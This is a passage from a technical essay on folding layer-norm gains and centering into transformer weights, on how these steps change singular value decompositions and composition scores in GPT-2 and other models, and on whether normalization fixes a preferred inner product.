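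Similarly, if components read the stream only through LayerNorms, no component uses the stream's mean, so we can replace each writing matrix W with PW and center the embeddings and output biases in the same way. The output metric becomes G_out = P, which gives the all-ones direction **1** zero length, and all output singular directions with nonzero singular values become orthogonal to **1**. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm act on it identically, apart from the bias.

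Centering usually changes the SVD less than folding in the gain does. PW differs from W by a matrix of rank one, so the i-th singular value of PW lies between the i-th and (i+1)-th singular values of W. The gain can rescale all d coordinates by different amounts.

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so centering would change the model's function. The folded matrix is therefore WD, with no P and usually no β. *Dead Directions* also proves that, with RMSNorm, no direction computed from the gain alone is dead for every input distribution unless some gain is exactly zero.

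A model with LayerNorm can still contain a component that reads the residual stream without normalization. For example, the first layer of the Ettin decoder models has no normalization before its attention. According to the change log in *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, TransformerLens therefore disables both folding and centering for these models.

TransformerLens can also center the unembedding by subtracting the average row of W_U from every row. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, but the SVD of W_U does, because centering removes what all tokens have in common. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that a processed model's logits will not match the original's. In exact arithmetic, centering the unembedding accounts for all of that difference, because folding the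 gains and centering the writing matrices of a LayerNorm model don't change its logits.

In practice, rounding also introduces small errors. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few selected subnetworks, and a tiny error can change the selection. For such models, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* suggests skipping the processing or raising the numerical precision. In tests on Mixtral at half precision, the absolute errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

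### Each layer norm has its own gain

Each layer of GPT-2 has two layer norms. The gain of one folds into W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the gain of the other folds into W_in. The gain of the final layer norm folds into W_U. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the corresponding algebra for Llama, where the MLP has two reading matrices that share one gain.

Folding changes only the matrices that read from the stream, and it uses a different D at each layer norm. A change of basis for the stream would also transform the writing matrices, and it would use the same A in every layer. Folding expresses the input of every reading matrix in the coordinates of the stream itself. Before folding, the input singular vectors of W_in in layers 3 and 10 are in coordinate systems stretched by different gains, so comparing their entries means little. To check whether a late component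 reads what an early one writes, we need the product W_read D P W_write, which contains the reader's gain. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that processing the weights substantially changes the composition score, a measure of this kind for pairs of attention heads.

Folding turns an OV matrix M into MDP, which applies the gain only on the reading side. This changes the eigenvalues and can produce nonzero ones where there were none. For example, suppose a head in an RMSNorm model reads along r = (1, −1) and writes along u = (1, 1). These directions are orthogonal, so the raw OV matrix has only zero eigenvalues. With a gain of (3, 1), the head reads the stream along (3, −1), and the folded matrix has an eigenvalue of 2. With a gain of (1, 3), the eigenvalue is −2. The gain therefore determines whether the head reinforces or cancels the direction it writes, although it appears to do neither on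 the raw weights.

Both sides of a QK matrix M receive their input through the same layer norm, so folding in the gains turns M into DMD before centering. This is the change-of-basis rule for QK matrices with A = D⁻¹.

Wang and colleagues also propose giving the queries, keys and values separate gains, which improved training in their experiments. In such a model, the two sides of the QK matrix would have different metrics.

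### How unequal the gains are

Gains make up a tiny part of a model. Wang and colleagues counted 80,640 in a Llama model with 1.03 billion parameters. They also proved that when a layer norm comes directly before a linear map, its gains add nothing to what the model can compute, because the map's matrix can absorb them. Yet when they trained a 0.12-billion-parameter Llama model without gains, the final loss was about 0.028 higher, and it was still about 0.015 higher after they retuned the learning rate. They attribute this to gains speeding up training.

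Their analysis of a simplified case also suggests why gains become unequal. They consider one gain vector and one matrix W, learning a linear target from evenly spread inputs by continuous gradient descent, with W starting at zero and all gains at 1. Throughout training, the gain of coordinate j and the j-th column w_j of W satisfy

γ_j² = 1 + ‖w_j‖²

The longer a column grows, the larger its gain, so folding multiplies the longest columns by the largest factors. If two columns of the folded matrix have lengths 1 and 10, for example, the formula gives stored columns of length about 0.79 and 3.08, with gains of 1.27 and 3.24. The tenfold difference in length in the matrix the network effectively applies is therefore only about fourfold in the stored weights. The formula will not hold exactly in real training, which has weight decay, other optimizers and several matrices behind one gain, but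 it gives a reason to expect folding to do more than add random variation to the columns.

Measured gains are often far from 1. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found gains above 1 in Qwen and below 1 in a model with gated linear attention, which needs less compute than the usual softmax attention. In a wider comparison, gains often reached about 100 in softmax-attention models, against about 2 in linear-attention models, and generally increased with depth. On Ceramic AI's website, Liu, Costello and Costello report values of around 300, and some negative values, in the later layers of Google's Gemma models. They find that the gains in Llama, Phi and OLMo seem to decay towards zero, while those in Qwen and Mistral grow slowly.

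They attribute these differences to weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters during training. Wang and colleagues likewise note that the training code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs in whether it applies weight decay to the gains. If weight decay does cause the differences, then how a model divides its scale between W and D depends partly on a training setting, and so does an SVD of the raw W.

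Gains can be large without being unequal, so the relevant measure is the spread within a single gain vector. We can compute this from the checkpoint without running the model.

### The final norm and tied embeddings

Folding the final gain D_f changes the unembedding to W_U D_f P but leaves the embedding unchanged apart from centering, so GPT-2's embedding and unembedding are no longer the same matrix. Software has to copy the shared matrix first, or folding will also rescale the token embeddings.

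The method for turning singular vectors into lists of words therefore depends on whether they are input or output directions. An output direction u has a direct effect on the logits proportional to W_U D_f P u, which includes the final gain. An input direction of a folded reading matrix should be scored by its dot products with the token embeddings, without the final gain. Millidge and Black used the same matrix for both kinds of vector, which weights the coordinates incorrectly for at least one kind if the final gain is very uneven.

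### Models with other kinds of normalization

Some models store each gain as an offset from 1. For Gemma, vLLM, a library for running language models, computes x · (1 + w) instead of x · w, where w is the stored parameter, so the correct folding matrix is D = I + diag(w). Code that uses diag(w) removes every coordinate whose stored value is 0, although its actual gain is 1. According to vLLM's *llmcompressor.modeling.offset_norm*, model compression methods that rescale the gains also give incorrect results on Gemma and Qwen3-Next unless the parameters are converted first. If the negative values that Liu and colleagues found are stored offsets, any above −1 still corresponds to a positive gain.

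Other models normalize the output of a sublayer before adding it to the stream. Gemma 3 does this in addition to normalizing the input. If the MLP's last matrix produces y = W_out h, the stream receives

D_out y / RMS(y) = (D_out W_out)h / RMS(W_out h)

The directions that can appear in the stream are therefore those of D_out W_out, and decomposing this matrix amounts to using the output metric G_out = D_out². We can compute its SVD, but we cannot replace W_out with D_out W_out and delete the gain, because the normalization divides by the length of y measured before the gain is applied. For this reason, Wang and colleagues count these gains as adding to what the model can compute. In Gemma 3, an OV matrix M becomes D_out M D_in, with different gains on its two sides. All heads in a layer share a divisor, since the normalization acts on their sum.

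*Peri-LN* (2025) reports that models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters performed slightly better with learned output gains than with gains fixed at 1. When all the output gains are fixed at 1, D_out is the identity, so folding it into the weights does not change them.

OLMo 2 normalizes only the outputs of its sublayers, so its attention and MLP input matrices act on the residual stream directly and have no input gain to fold. BERT and the original GPT normalize the stream itself after each addition, so the gain rescales both the input to the next sublayer and the vector that bypasses that sublayer. Folding the gain into the next sublayer's input matrices would remove it from the bypassing vector.

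Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also normalize queries and keys. As *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) describes, a query or key vector z becomes g ⊙ z / RMS(z), apart from a small constant for numerical stability, and the gain g is the same for all tokens. If we ignore position encodings and write D_q and D_k for the query and key gains, the matrix in the attention score becomes

D W_Qᵀ D_q D_k W_K D

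The divisor RMS(z) depends on the input's direction as well as its length, which weakens the usual interpretation of singular values. For example, if a normalized stream vector lies along one input singular direction of W_Q D, the query after normalization does not depend on the corresponding singular value. The singular values matter only when an input mixes several singular directions, because they then determine the proportions of the corresponding output directions in the query. MiniMax-M2 normalizes the queries of all heads together, so the scale of one head's query also depends on the other heads' queries. Many models apply position encodings between the two gains, so D_q and D_k are no longer adjacent.

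### Biases as an extra column

Folding moves Wβ into the bias, so an SVD of the matrix alone does not include it. Ahmad and colleagues include biases by extending the input with a constant 1 and adding the bias to the matrix as an extra column. In our column-vector convention, Wx + b becomes [b W] times (1, x), and they take the SVD of [b W].

We could extend the input with any positive constant c instead of 1 and use the column b/c, which would leave the output unchanged but change the SVD. For example, let W = diag(2, 1) and b = (0, 3). The squared singular values of [b/c W] are 4 and 1 + 9/c², with output directions along the first and second axes respectively. With c = 1 the second value is 10, so the leading output direction is the second axis. With c = 2 it is 3.25, so the leading direction is the first axis. Choosing c therefore means choosing a metric for the extra coordinate. For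 a folded matrix, c = 1 has some justification, because the entries of x̂ have a mean square of 1, so the constant is about as large as a typical entry. This justification does not apply to an unnormalized stream vector.

Each attention layer has a single output bias, which Ahmad and colleagues divide equally among the heads, although nothing in the network assigns any of it to a particular head. Their extended QK matrix also contains entries that don't affect the attention pattern. The score between positions i and j includes x_iᵀW_Qᵀb_K and b_Qᵀb_K, neither of which involves j. Both add the same amount to all the scores of position i, so the softmax cancels them. The SVD still includes these entries, so a large key bias could produce a leading singular direction with little influence on where the head attends.

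### The changed default in TransformerLens

Through version 2, TransformerLens's standard loader, HookedTransformer, folded the gains and centered the writing matrices and the unembedding by default. On 17 April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which keeps the weights as the checkpoint stores them. Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode` after loading.

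The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest behavioural change. The attention matrices keep their old names and shapes, so a script that computes the SVD of W_V can run without an error under both loaders, but for GPT-2 it decomposes WDP under the old loader and W under the new one. The difference comes from replacing the old loading call with the recommended one, not from upgrading the library, since the old loader still works in version 3 and still processes the weights. Knowing only that a paper used TransformerLens is therefore not enough to tell which matrices it decomposed.

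The project plans to remove the old loader in version 4. Larson said the maintainers intended to do this but had not yet made it official, while a warning in the TransformerLens documentation presents the removal as settled. In early September 2026, the repository still listed the old loader as deprecated but usable.

The software does not fold the gains for every architecture, even when the user requests it. According to the change log, folding is off for LLaDA 2, whose queries, keys and values share one fused matrix, and for Laguna, whose layers have different numbers of heads. These restrictions come from how the software arranges the weights, and the algebra above would still work.

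One can easily check whether a matrix is raw or processed. In a LayerNorm model, a fully processed reading matrix sends the all-ones vector to zero, up to rounding, while a raw one almost never does. In an RMSNorm model, one can check whether the normalization layer still applies a gain other than 1. The compatibility function overwrites the weights and, according to TransformerLens, cannot restore them, so comparing the raw and folded decompositions requires a saved copy of the raw matrices or a second copy of the model.

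## Measured effects of folding, and what published studies did

How much folding changes a trained model's decomposition depends on its weights and gains. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured a related effect in GPT-2 small, using two scores for how strongly an earlier attention head can influence a later one. They computed both scores from the checkpoint weights, then again after folding the gains and centering the matrices. This processing leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so any change in a score comes from how the score is calculated from the weights.

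### The composition score and the projection kernel

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021. If the earlier head writes to the stream through a matrix M and the later head reads from it through M′, the score is

CS(M′, M) = ‖M′M‖_F / (‖M′‖_F ‖M‖_F)

M is the earlier head's OV matrix. M′ is the later head's QK matrix if the information goes into that head's keys, the transpose of the QK matrix if it goes into the queries, and the later head's OV matrix if it goes into the values. Yamagiwa and colleagues label these cases OK, OQ and OV, with the earlier head's letter first.

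Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the square of the score in terms of singular directions:

CS² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Here θ_kl is the angle between the k-th input singular direction of M′ and the l-th output singular direction of M. The weight p_k is the k-th squared singular value of M′ divided by the sum of all its squared singular values, and q_l is defined the same way for M. The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines. If p_k is 0.9 for one singular direction of M′, the score depends mostly on how closely that direction aligns with the earlier head's output.

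Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer the projection kernel, which ignores singular values. It compares the subspace S that the earlier head can write to (the column space of W_O) with the subspace S′ that the later head can read from (the row space of W_Q, W_K or W_V). If the columns of U and U′ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, then

PK(S, S′) = ‖UᵀU′‖_F² = Σ_i cos²θ_i

The θ_i are the principal angles between S and S′. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in S and one in S′, the second is the smallest angle among vectors orthogonal to the first pair, and so on. In GPT-2 small each subspace has 64 dimensions, so the kernel ranges from 0 to 64. If each subspace is spanned by axes of the same orthonormal coordinate system, the kernel equals the number of axes they share. Wang's formula gives the same kernel, up to a constant factor, when every weight is 1/64.

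Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an average kernel of 64²/768, or about 5.3. Wang proves that randomly rotating either side gives an average squared composition score (CS²) of exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small, where d = 768, a typical chance score is therefore about 0.036.

### Raw and processed weights in GPT-2 small

For each of OQ, OK and OV, Yamagiwa and colleagues drew a diagram of the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads, out of 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. With the projection kernel, 57 of the 60 connections appeared in the diagrams for both the raw and processed weights (19 for OQ, 20 for OK and 18 for OV). With the composition score, only 16 of the 60 appeared in both (1 for OQ, 4 for OK and 11 for OV).

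The composition diagrams also changed. Connections between distant layers appeared only for OV on the raw weights, but also for OQ and OK on the processed weights. After processing, many pairs of heads were connected in both the OQ and OK diagrams.

A top-20 list can exaggerate small changes, because a pair just above the cutoff may fall just below it. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore also correlated the raw and processed scores across all 10,296 pairs of heads, for all 16 combinations of query, key, value and output weights. For the kernel, the correlations were all close to 1, with a mean of 0.989. For the composition score, they were lower whenever query or key weights were involved. The lowest was 0.546, for the earlier head's key weights paired with the later head's output weights. No information flows along that pairing, since a head does not write through its keys, but the pairing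 uses the same QK and OV matrices as the others.

Their main comparison of the two scores used the raw weights, and in it the kernel picked out known circuits in GPT-2 small more clearly. Using the raw weights puts the composition score at a disadvantage, because the later head reads the stream through M′DP and a raw score of M′M leaves out the gain between the two heads. The kernel also leaves out the gain, but its scores hardly depend on it here.

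### Why queries and keys may change more than values

The query, key and value weights of a layer all receive the same gain, but the scores between two sets of query or key weights changed more than the scores between two sets of value weights. The difference appeared in both measures, especially the composition score. Yamagiwa and colleagues do not explain it.

The algebra accounts for some of the extra change in the composition score, which uses whole QK and OV matrices. Folding puts the gain on both sides of a QK matrix but on only one side of an OV matrix, so a score between two QK matrices contains four gain factors and one between two OV matrices contains two.

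This can't explain the difference in the kernel, which uses W_Q, W_K and W_V separately and so includes each gain once. That difference may arise because the query and key weights rely more on coordinates with unusually large or small gains. The measure may also contribute, because Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the changes by mean squared error. If query and key scores already vary more, the same relative change produces a larger error. In the early layers (1 and 2, counting from 0), the composition scores between heads' query weights, and between their key weights, rose after processing.

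Mild, random variation in the gains is unlikely to have reordered the composition scores so thoroughly. If a reading direction and a writing direction are both spread evenly over 768 coordinates, gains that vary by 20% typically change their cosine by only about 0.2/√768, or 0.007. The cosine between two random directions is about 0.036 in size, so the strongest connections should remain among the strongest after such a small change.

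A few coordinates with extreme gains could have a much larger effect. If all the gains are equal except one, WD differs from a multiple of W by a matrix of rank one, so the old and new reading subspaces share at least 63 of their 64 dimensions, and the kernel changes by at most 1. The composition score can still change a lot, because a single large gain can put most of the weight p_k on one direction.

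Centering could have a similar effect. Each row of a raw reading matrix can contain any multiple of γ⁻¹, which the layer norm makes irrelevant. If this component is large, it could dominate the raw composition score and vanish after processing, while again changing the kernel's dimension by at most 1. Yamagiwa and colleagues folded and centered together, so their scores cannot be used to separate the two explanations. Applying the two steps to GPT-2 small one at a time could separate them.

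### Subspaces can move too

The kernel is stable under folding in GPT-2 small, but the algebra does not guarantee this. Folding multiplies every row of W by D, so it turns the reading subspace S′ into DS′. DS′ equals S′ only if S′ has a basis in which each vector is nonzero only on coordinates with equal gains.

For example, suppose one head writes along (1, 1) and a later head reads along (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, so the kernel is 0. With a gain of (3, 1), the later head reads the normalized stream along (3, −1), and the kernel becomes 0.2. With a gain of (1, −1), it reads along (1, 1), and the kernel becomes 1, the maximum for two lines. A kernel of 0 between the raw weights therefore does not rule out that the later head reads exactly what the earlier head writes.

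Gains that vary by 20% rotate an evenly spread reading direction by about 11°, so its squared cosine with the original direction is 0.96. A high correlation between raw and folded kernels is therefore unsurprising in a model with mild gains or only a few extreme ones. In a model whose gains differ greatly across many coordinates, the kernel could change as much as the composition score does in GPT-2 small.

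The kernel also gets some of its stability by discarding information an SVD is supposed to provide. It weights a direction the head barely uses as heavily as the head's strongest direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that all the attention matrices in GPT-2 small have full rank 64, but that a few of their singular values are close to zero. The result therefore suggests that folding barely moves the space a head reads from, but the order and position of the singular directions within that space could still change a great deal.

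### What the SVD studies decomposed

To compare published singular vectors, a reader has to know whether the researchers folded the gains and whether they decomposed a single matrix or a product. Replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_OB⁻¹, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix B, does not change the OV matrix W_OW_V or the head's output. The SVD of the product is therefore the same for every B, but the SVD of W_V alone is not. Decomposing W_V alone requires an inner product on the 64-dimensional space inside the head as well as one on the residual stream. The kernel of W_V does not depend on B, because B leaves the row space of W_V unchanged. In an MLP, the nonlinearity between W_in and W_out acts on each entry separately, so inserting B and B⁻¹ in the same way would generally change the MLP's output.

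Recent studies differ on both points, and on what they do with the biases:

| Study | Matrices used | Gains and centering | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | value matrices of attention heads | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Franco and Crovella | QK product | folded and centered | inside the matrix |
| Ahmad and colleagues | QK and OV products; W_in and W_out singly | not specified | inside the matrix |
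| Gentile and colleagues | OV product | folded and centered | left out |
| Xue and Andrzejak | MLP matrices | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Wang | QK and OV products; single vectors for neurons | unconfirmed | left out |
| Franco and colleagues | QK product | unconfirmed | moved onto the token vectors |

Ahmad and colleagues report that, in a study of communication between layers, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) showed that heads communicate through specific singular directions of their value matrices. If Merullo and colleagues decomposed the value matrices alone, the directions they found depend on the basis inside each head as well as on the layer-norm gains.

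Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, account for every part of the layer norm. They fold the gain and bias into the weights, center the output matrices, and divide by each token's standard deviation when calculating how much one head contributes to another. They write the attention score between two tokens as a sum of 64 terms, one for each singular value of the QK matrix. To find the terms that matter, they discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less. In GPT-2 small, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used a single term, while a head that detects duplicate tokens used many.

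The 64 terms add up to the same attention score under any inner product, provided one transforms the token vectors to match. The number of terms that matter can change with the inner product, so Franco and Crovella's result is evidence about the folded decomposition in particular.

One suggested explanation for why singular vectors might line up with the features a head looks for is that training limits the size of the QK matrix. Among rank-one matrices with Frobenius norm 1, xyᵀ/(‖x‖‖y‖) gives the highest score to a pair of vectors x and y, so under such a limit, a head that has to attend to this pair might develop a singular term along x and y. But this argument depends on which matrix training limits. If it limits the stored matrix, which receives its inputs after the gain D, the best choice for normalized stream vectors x̂ and ŷ is proportional to (Dx̂)(Dŷ)ᵀ. Folding turns this into (D²x̂)(D²ŷ)ᵀ,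 so the folded singular vectors would line up with D²x̂ and D²ŷ instead of x̂ and ŷ.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Most of the signals they traced between components used only one singular direction. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and the description passed a statistical test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

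Franco and colleagues take the biases out of the matrix. They add a constant vector c_Q to the query token and c_K to the key token, chosen so that W_Qc_Q = b_Q and W_Kc_K = b_K, instead of adding an extra row and column to the matrix. This avoids choosing a scale for an extra constant coordinate. They do something similar with rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys according to their positions. The matrix that acts between two tokens is W_QᵀRW_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between them, so its singular vectors can change with distance. Franco and colleagues move the rotations onto the token vectors and decompose W_QᵀW_K, the matrix for distance zero. The attention scores stay exact, but using the zero-distance matrix is another choice that the model's function does not determine.

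Ahmad and colleagues used TransformerLens but do not specify whether they folded the gains. The library's standard loader folded them by default when the study came out in 2025 (version 4.0.0 removed that loader in September 2026, according to Yamagiwa and colleagues). So they probably decomposed folded matrices, unless they changed the settings or extracted the weights another way. By default, the loader also moved every head's value bias into the layer's shared output bias. Ahmad and colleagues split that bias equally among the heads, so with the default settings, the extra column of each head's matrix would include a twelfth of the value bias of each of GPT-2 small's 11 other heads.

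Their results show that a direction with a large singular value can matter little to the model's predictions. They trained a mask that scaled each singular direction by a factor between 0 and 1, while trying to preserve the model's predictions on a task. In a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something, about 9% of the directions reproduced the model's prediction 77% of the time. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values, rather than those the mask selected, preserved the predictions much less well. In a task about gendered pronouns, one direction in the last layer had a singular value of 22 and clearly promoted feminine words. The mask nearly removed it because its activation was almost the same for male and female names (0.755 and 0.774).

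SITH, Gentile and colleagues' method for CLIP, folds the gains before centering, which is the correct order. They leave out the division by the standard deviation because it doesn't affect the direction of the input. To interpret a singular vector, they pass it through the final layer norm and CLIP's output projection, then describe it as a combination of text concepts. For example, they describe the first singular vector of one head as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone" and similar phrases. This suits output directions, but they also do it for input directions, even though the final gain doesn't affect a head's input.

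They also edited the model by changing singular values. To make a classifier less dependent on the backgrounds of bird photographs, they had GPT-5-mini rate the descriptions of 4,096 singular vectors, then zeroed the singular values of those related to backgrounds or locations. With another inner product, the terms of the decomposition would be different matrices, so deleting the ones labelled "background" would change the model differently.

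In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into units. Each unit has a singular vector that detects an input pattern and an "effector" vector that the detector switches on. Whether they folded the layer-norm gains into the weights matters most for the detectors, since these read the residual stream through a layer norm.

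Wang's communication map applies the composition score to a whole model, including single neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. Across the models, 70–89% of head pairs were far from the chance level, either strongly aligned or unusually close to orthogonal. If the map uses raw weights, some of that structure may be irrelevant to the model. For instance, a writer and a reader can overlap along the all-ones vector, which LayerNorm removes before the reader's input. Wang also tested the map by removing one community of heads, which reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%. This is good evidence that the group matters, whichever weights the map came from, but not that each individual score is right. The full map of GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds to compute on a consumer graphics card, so computing it for both raw and folded weights would take half a minute.

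### Comparing the singular vectors themselves

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured scores between heads. It is unclear whether anyone has published a direct comparison of a transformer's singular vectors before and after folding. The comparison is easy to compute, but it gives the wrong answer unless the two sets of input vectors are first converted to the same coordinates.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the top input vectors of W and WD differed by 29.5° when compared without conversion. In W's coordinates, they differed by about 5° as reading directions and 40° as activation directions. Anyone reporting how far folding moves an input singular vector therefore has to convert it first and say whether they are treating it as a reading direction or an activation direction. The output vectors of a reading matrix need no conversion.

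Individual singular vectors are also hard to compare when their singular values are close, because a small change to the matrix can mix them. One can instead take the top k reading directions from each decomposition, convert them to the same coordinates, and compute the projection kernel between the two subspaces they span. For an attention head in GPT-2 small, both subspaces lie within the same 64-dimensional space, so the baseline for random subspaces is k²/64 rather than k²/768. With k = 10, two unrelated subspaces would score about 1.6 out of 10.

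Even a large difference would not show which decomposition is better. To compare them, one could repeat Franco and Crovella's count of the terms that make up each attention score, or retrain Ahmad and colleagues' masks, using the same prompts and several inner products. A decomposition that needs fewer terms to reproduce the same behaviour would at least describe it more compactly.

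## Whether normalization layers single out an inner product

Perhaps no inner product is better than any other. If a network feeds a hidden vector h straight into a matrix W, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible A. This replacement can change the lengths of hidden vectors and the angles between them, so lengths and angles seem to be properties of the coordinates and not of the network.

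Cain (2026) makes this argument in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* and demonstrates it on two small image classifiers. The first was a two-layer perceptron trained on Digits, a set of handwritten numerals. Cain multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and applied the inverse in the final classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors changed by 0.133 on average. In the second, a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average change was 0.050.

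Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The Jaccard overlap of the two lists (the number of neighbours they share, divided by the number of distinct neighbours in both lists combined) averaged about 0.72 in both networks, so roughly 1.6 of the ten neighbours were new. The distortion grew with the ratio of A's largest singular value to its smallest. At a ratio of 1, A is orthogonal up to scale, so the cosines stayed the same. At a ratio of 20, 37% of the CIFAR-10 images had a different nearest neighbour.

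The algebra is correct, but Cain altered both networks just before a linear readout, where the matrix that undoes the change acts directly on the hidden vector. In most transformers, a nonlinear normalization step comes before every matrix that reads the residual stream. Cain mentions that normalization layers may restrict the choice of coordinates.

### The argument from RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides the residual stream vector x by ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. The network therefore computes xᵀx, the dot product of x with itself, every time it normalizes.

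Suppose we change the stream to x′ = Ax and leave the normalization as it is. Ignoring the gain for now, a reading matrix W used to receive √d x/‖x‖ and now receives √d Ax/‖Ax‖. To undo the change, we need a new matrix W′ with

W′Ax / ‖Ax‖ = Wx / ‖x‖  for every x

Write s(x) = ‖Ax‖/‖x‖ for the factor by which A stretches x. Then W′Ax = s(x)Wx. The left side is linear in x, so the right side must be too:

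s(x + y)(Wx + Wy) = s(x)Wx + s(y)Wy

If Wx and Wy are linearly independent, their coefficients on the two sides must match, so s(x) = s(y). If W has rank two or more, s is the same for any two vectors x and y outside its kernel, because when Wx and Wy are linearly dependent we can compare both with a third vector z for which Wz is independent of them. By continuity, s also takes this value on the kernel. So A stretches every vector by the same factor, and therefore A = cQ for some orthogonal Q.

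Otherwise the correction can fail, as it does for A = diag(3, 1). Applying A first does not change what (1, 0) or (0, 1) normalizes to, so W′ would have to agree with W on both axes, and hence everywhere. But (1, 1) normalizes to itself, while A(1, 1) = (3, 1) normalizes to about (1.34, 0.45), so no fixed matrix can correct all three vectors.

Orthogonal changes of basis preserve the model's outputs, because RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x). In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) call this computational invariance and prove that the outputs stay the same if one applies Q to the embeddings and to everything that writes to the residual stream, then undoes it in every reading matrix and in the unembedding. Q has to be the same in every layer, as *ARO* (2026) also stresses, because all the layers add to one stream.

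SliceGPT uses this freedom to compress models. It rotates the stream onto its principal components and deletes the smallest ones. At a slicing level of 25%, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Llama-2 70B on WikiText-2 rose from 3.32 to 4.60. As a baseline, Ashkboos and colleagues tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms, but perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. This is some evidence against treating the stored coordinates as the natural units of the stream.

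If the gain has to remain a separate vector, however, a rotation is allowed only if it keeps every norm's gain matrix D diagonal. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal at every norm on the stream. If no two coordinates meet this condition, the only orthogonal changes left are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. In five public checkpoints, including Llama-3.2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, Sweeney found many ties within single norms but no two coordinates with equal gains at every norm.

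When the gains are kept separate, the stored coordinates look special only because of the checkpoint's format. We can multiply γ_k by any positive number t_k and divide column k of every matrix applied to that norm's output by t_k. The network still computes the same function, but the SVD of each raw W changes. The folded matrix WD does not depend on t_k, and folding leaves no diagonal gain to block a rotation. Sweeney agrees that folding makes all orthogonal changes available, and objects only that they destroy the identity of individual coordinates. That matters for copying a list of coordinates from one model to another, but not for finding directions.

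After folding, the only linear changes of the stream that the network can absorb are A = cQ. These are exactly the changes that preserve the singular directions of every matrix. Because the normalization removes c, a folded reading matrix WD becomes WDQᵀ, which has the same singular values. A writing matrix W becomes cQW, so its singular values are meaningful only relative to those of other writing matrices in the same model.

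This argument assumes that RMSNorm keeps its standard form. If we may rewrite the normalization too, any invertible A is possible, provided we divide by √(x′ᵀGx′/d), with G = A⁻ᵀA⁻¹, instead of by RMS(x′). The formula for the normalization then contains the metric G, and the weighted SVD under G gives back the original directions. Changing coordinates changes how we write the quadratic form that the network computes, but does not remove it. This is the best reply to the claim that all inner products are equal.

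The argument also weakens a criticism of the composition score. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that inserting AA⁻¹ between two heads' matrices leaves their product unchanged but generally changes the score, because the norms in the denominator change. With a normalization between the heads, this insertion gives another set of weights for the same network only if A is a scaled rotation, and such an A doesn't change the score of the folded matrices.

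### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm divides by ‖Px‖/√d, where ‖Px‖ is the length of x after centering, so it treats the all-ones direction **1** differently from the others. A rotation that moves this direction changes the function. Sweeney tested this on GPT-2 by flipping the signs of coordinates independently, which would not change the output of an RMSNorm model. The logits changed by up to 105.8. Across seven architectures, the relabelings that the theory allows changed the logits by no more than about 0.0001.

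*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) concludes that LayerNorm leaves the rotations that keep **1** fixed, which are the rotations of a (d − 1)-dimensional space. There is also some freedom that is not orthogonal. For example,

A = I + (t/d)**11**ᵀ

multiplies the mean of the stream by 1 + t and leaves the rest alone. LayerNorm discards the mean, so the function stays the same for any t. The normalization therefore defines lengths and angles among centered vectors but assigns no length to **1**.

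The ordinary dot product does assign it one, so the SVD of an uncentered writing matrix depends on t, which the function does not determine. Centering the writing matrices removes this dependence, since PA = P, and this is a better reason to center them than tidiness.

Ashkboos and colleagues convert a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model by centering the writing matrices and folding the gains, and can then rotate it freely in all d dimensions. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use the same conversion to compare independently trained models. They align two models with a single orthogonal matrix for the stream, along with reorderings of neurons and reweightings of heads, and then interpolate linearly between their weights. For GPT-2 models and vision transformers, they found linear paths with little or no rise in loss, while reordering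 alone often left a loss barrier. This suggests that separate training runs can reach similar solutions in differently rotated coordinates, which would be surprising if the stored axes had a special role.

### How firm the premises are

In practice, RMSNorm adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Rotations remain exact symmetries, because ε does not depend on direction, but rescaling the whole stream becomes only an approximate one. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) restricts its main tests to exact symmetries and leaves out those that involve normalization, citing ε, the gains and the residual additions. Folding removes the gains from the normalization, and using one rotation throughout preserves the additions.

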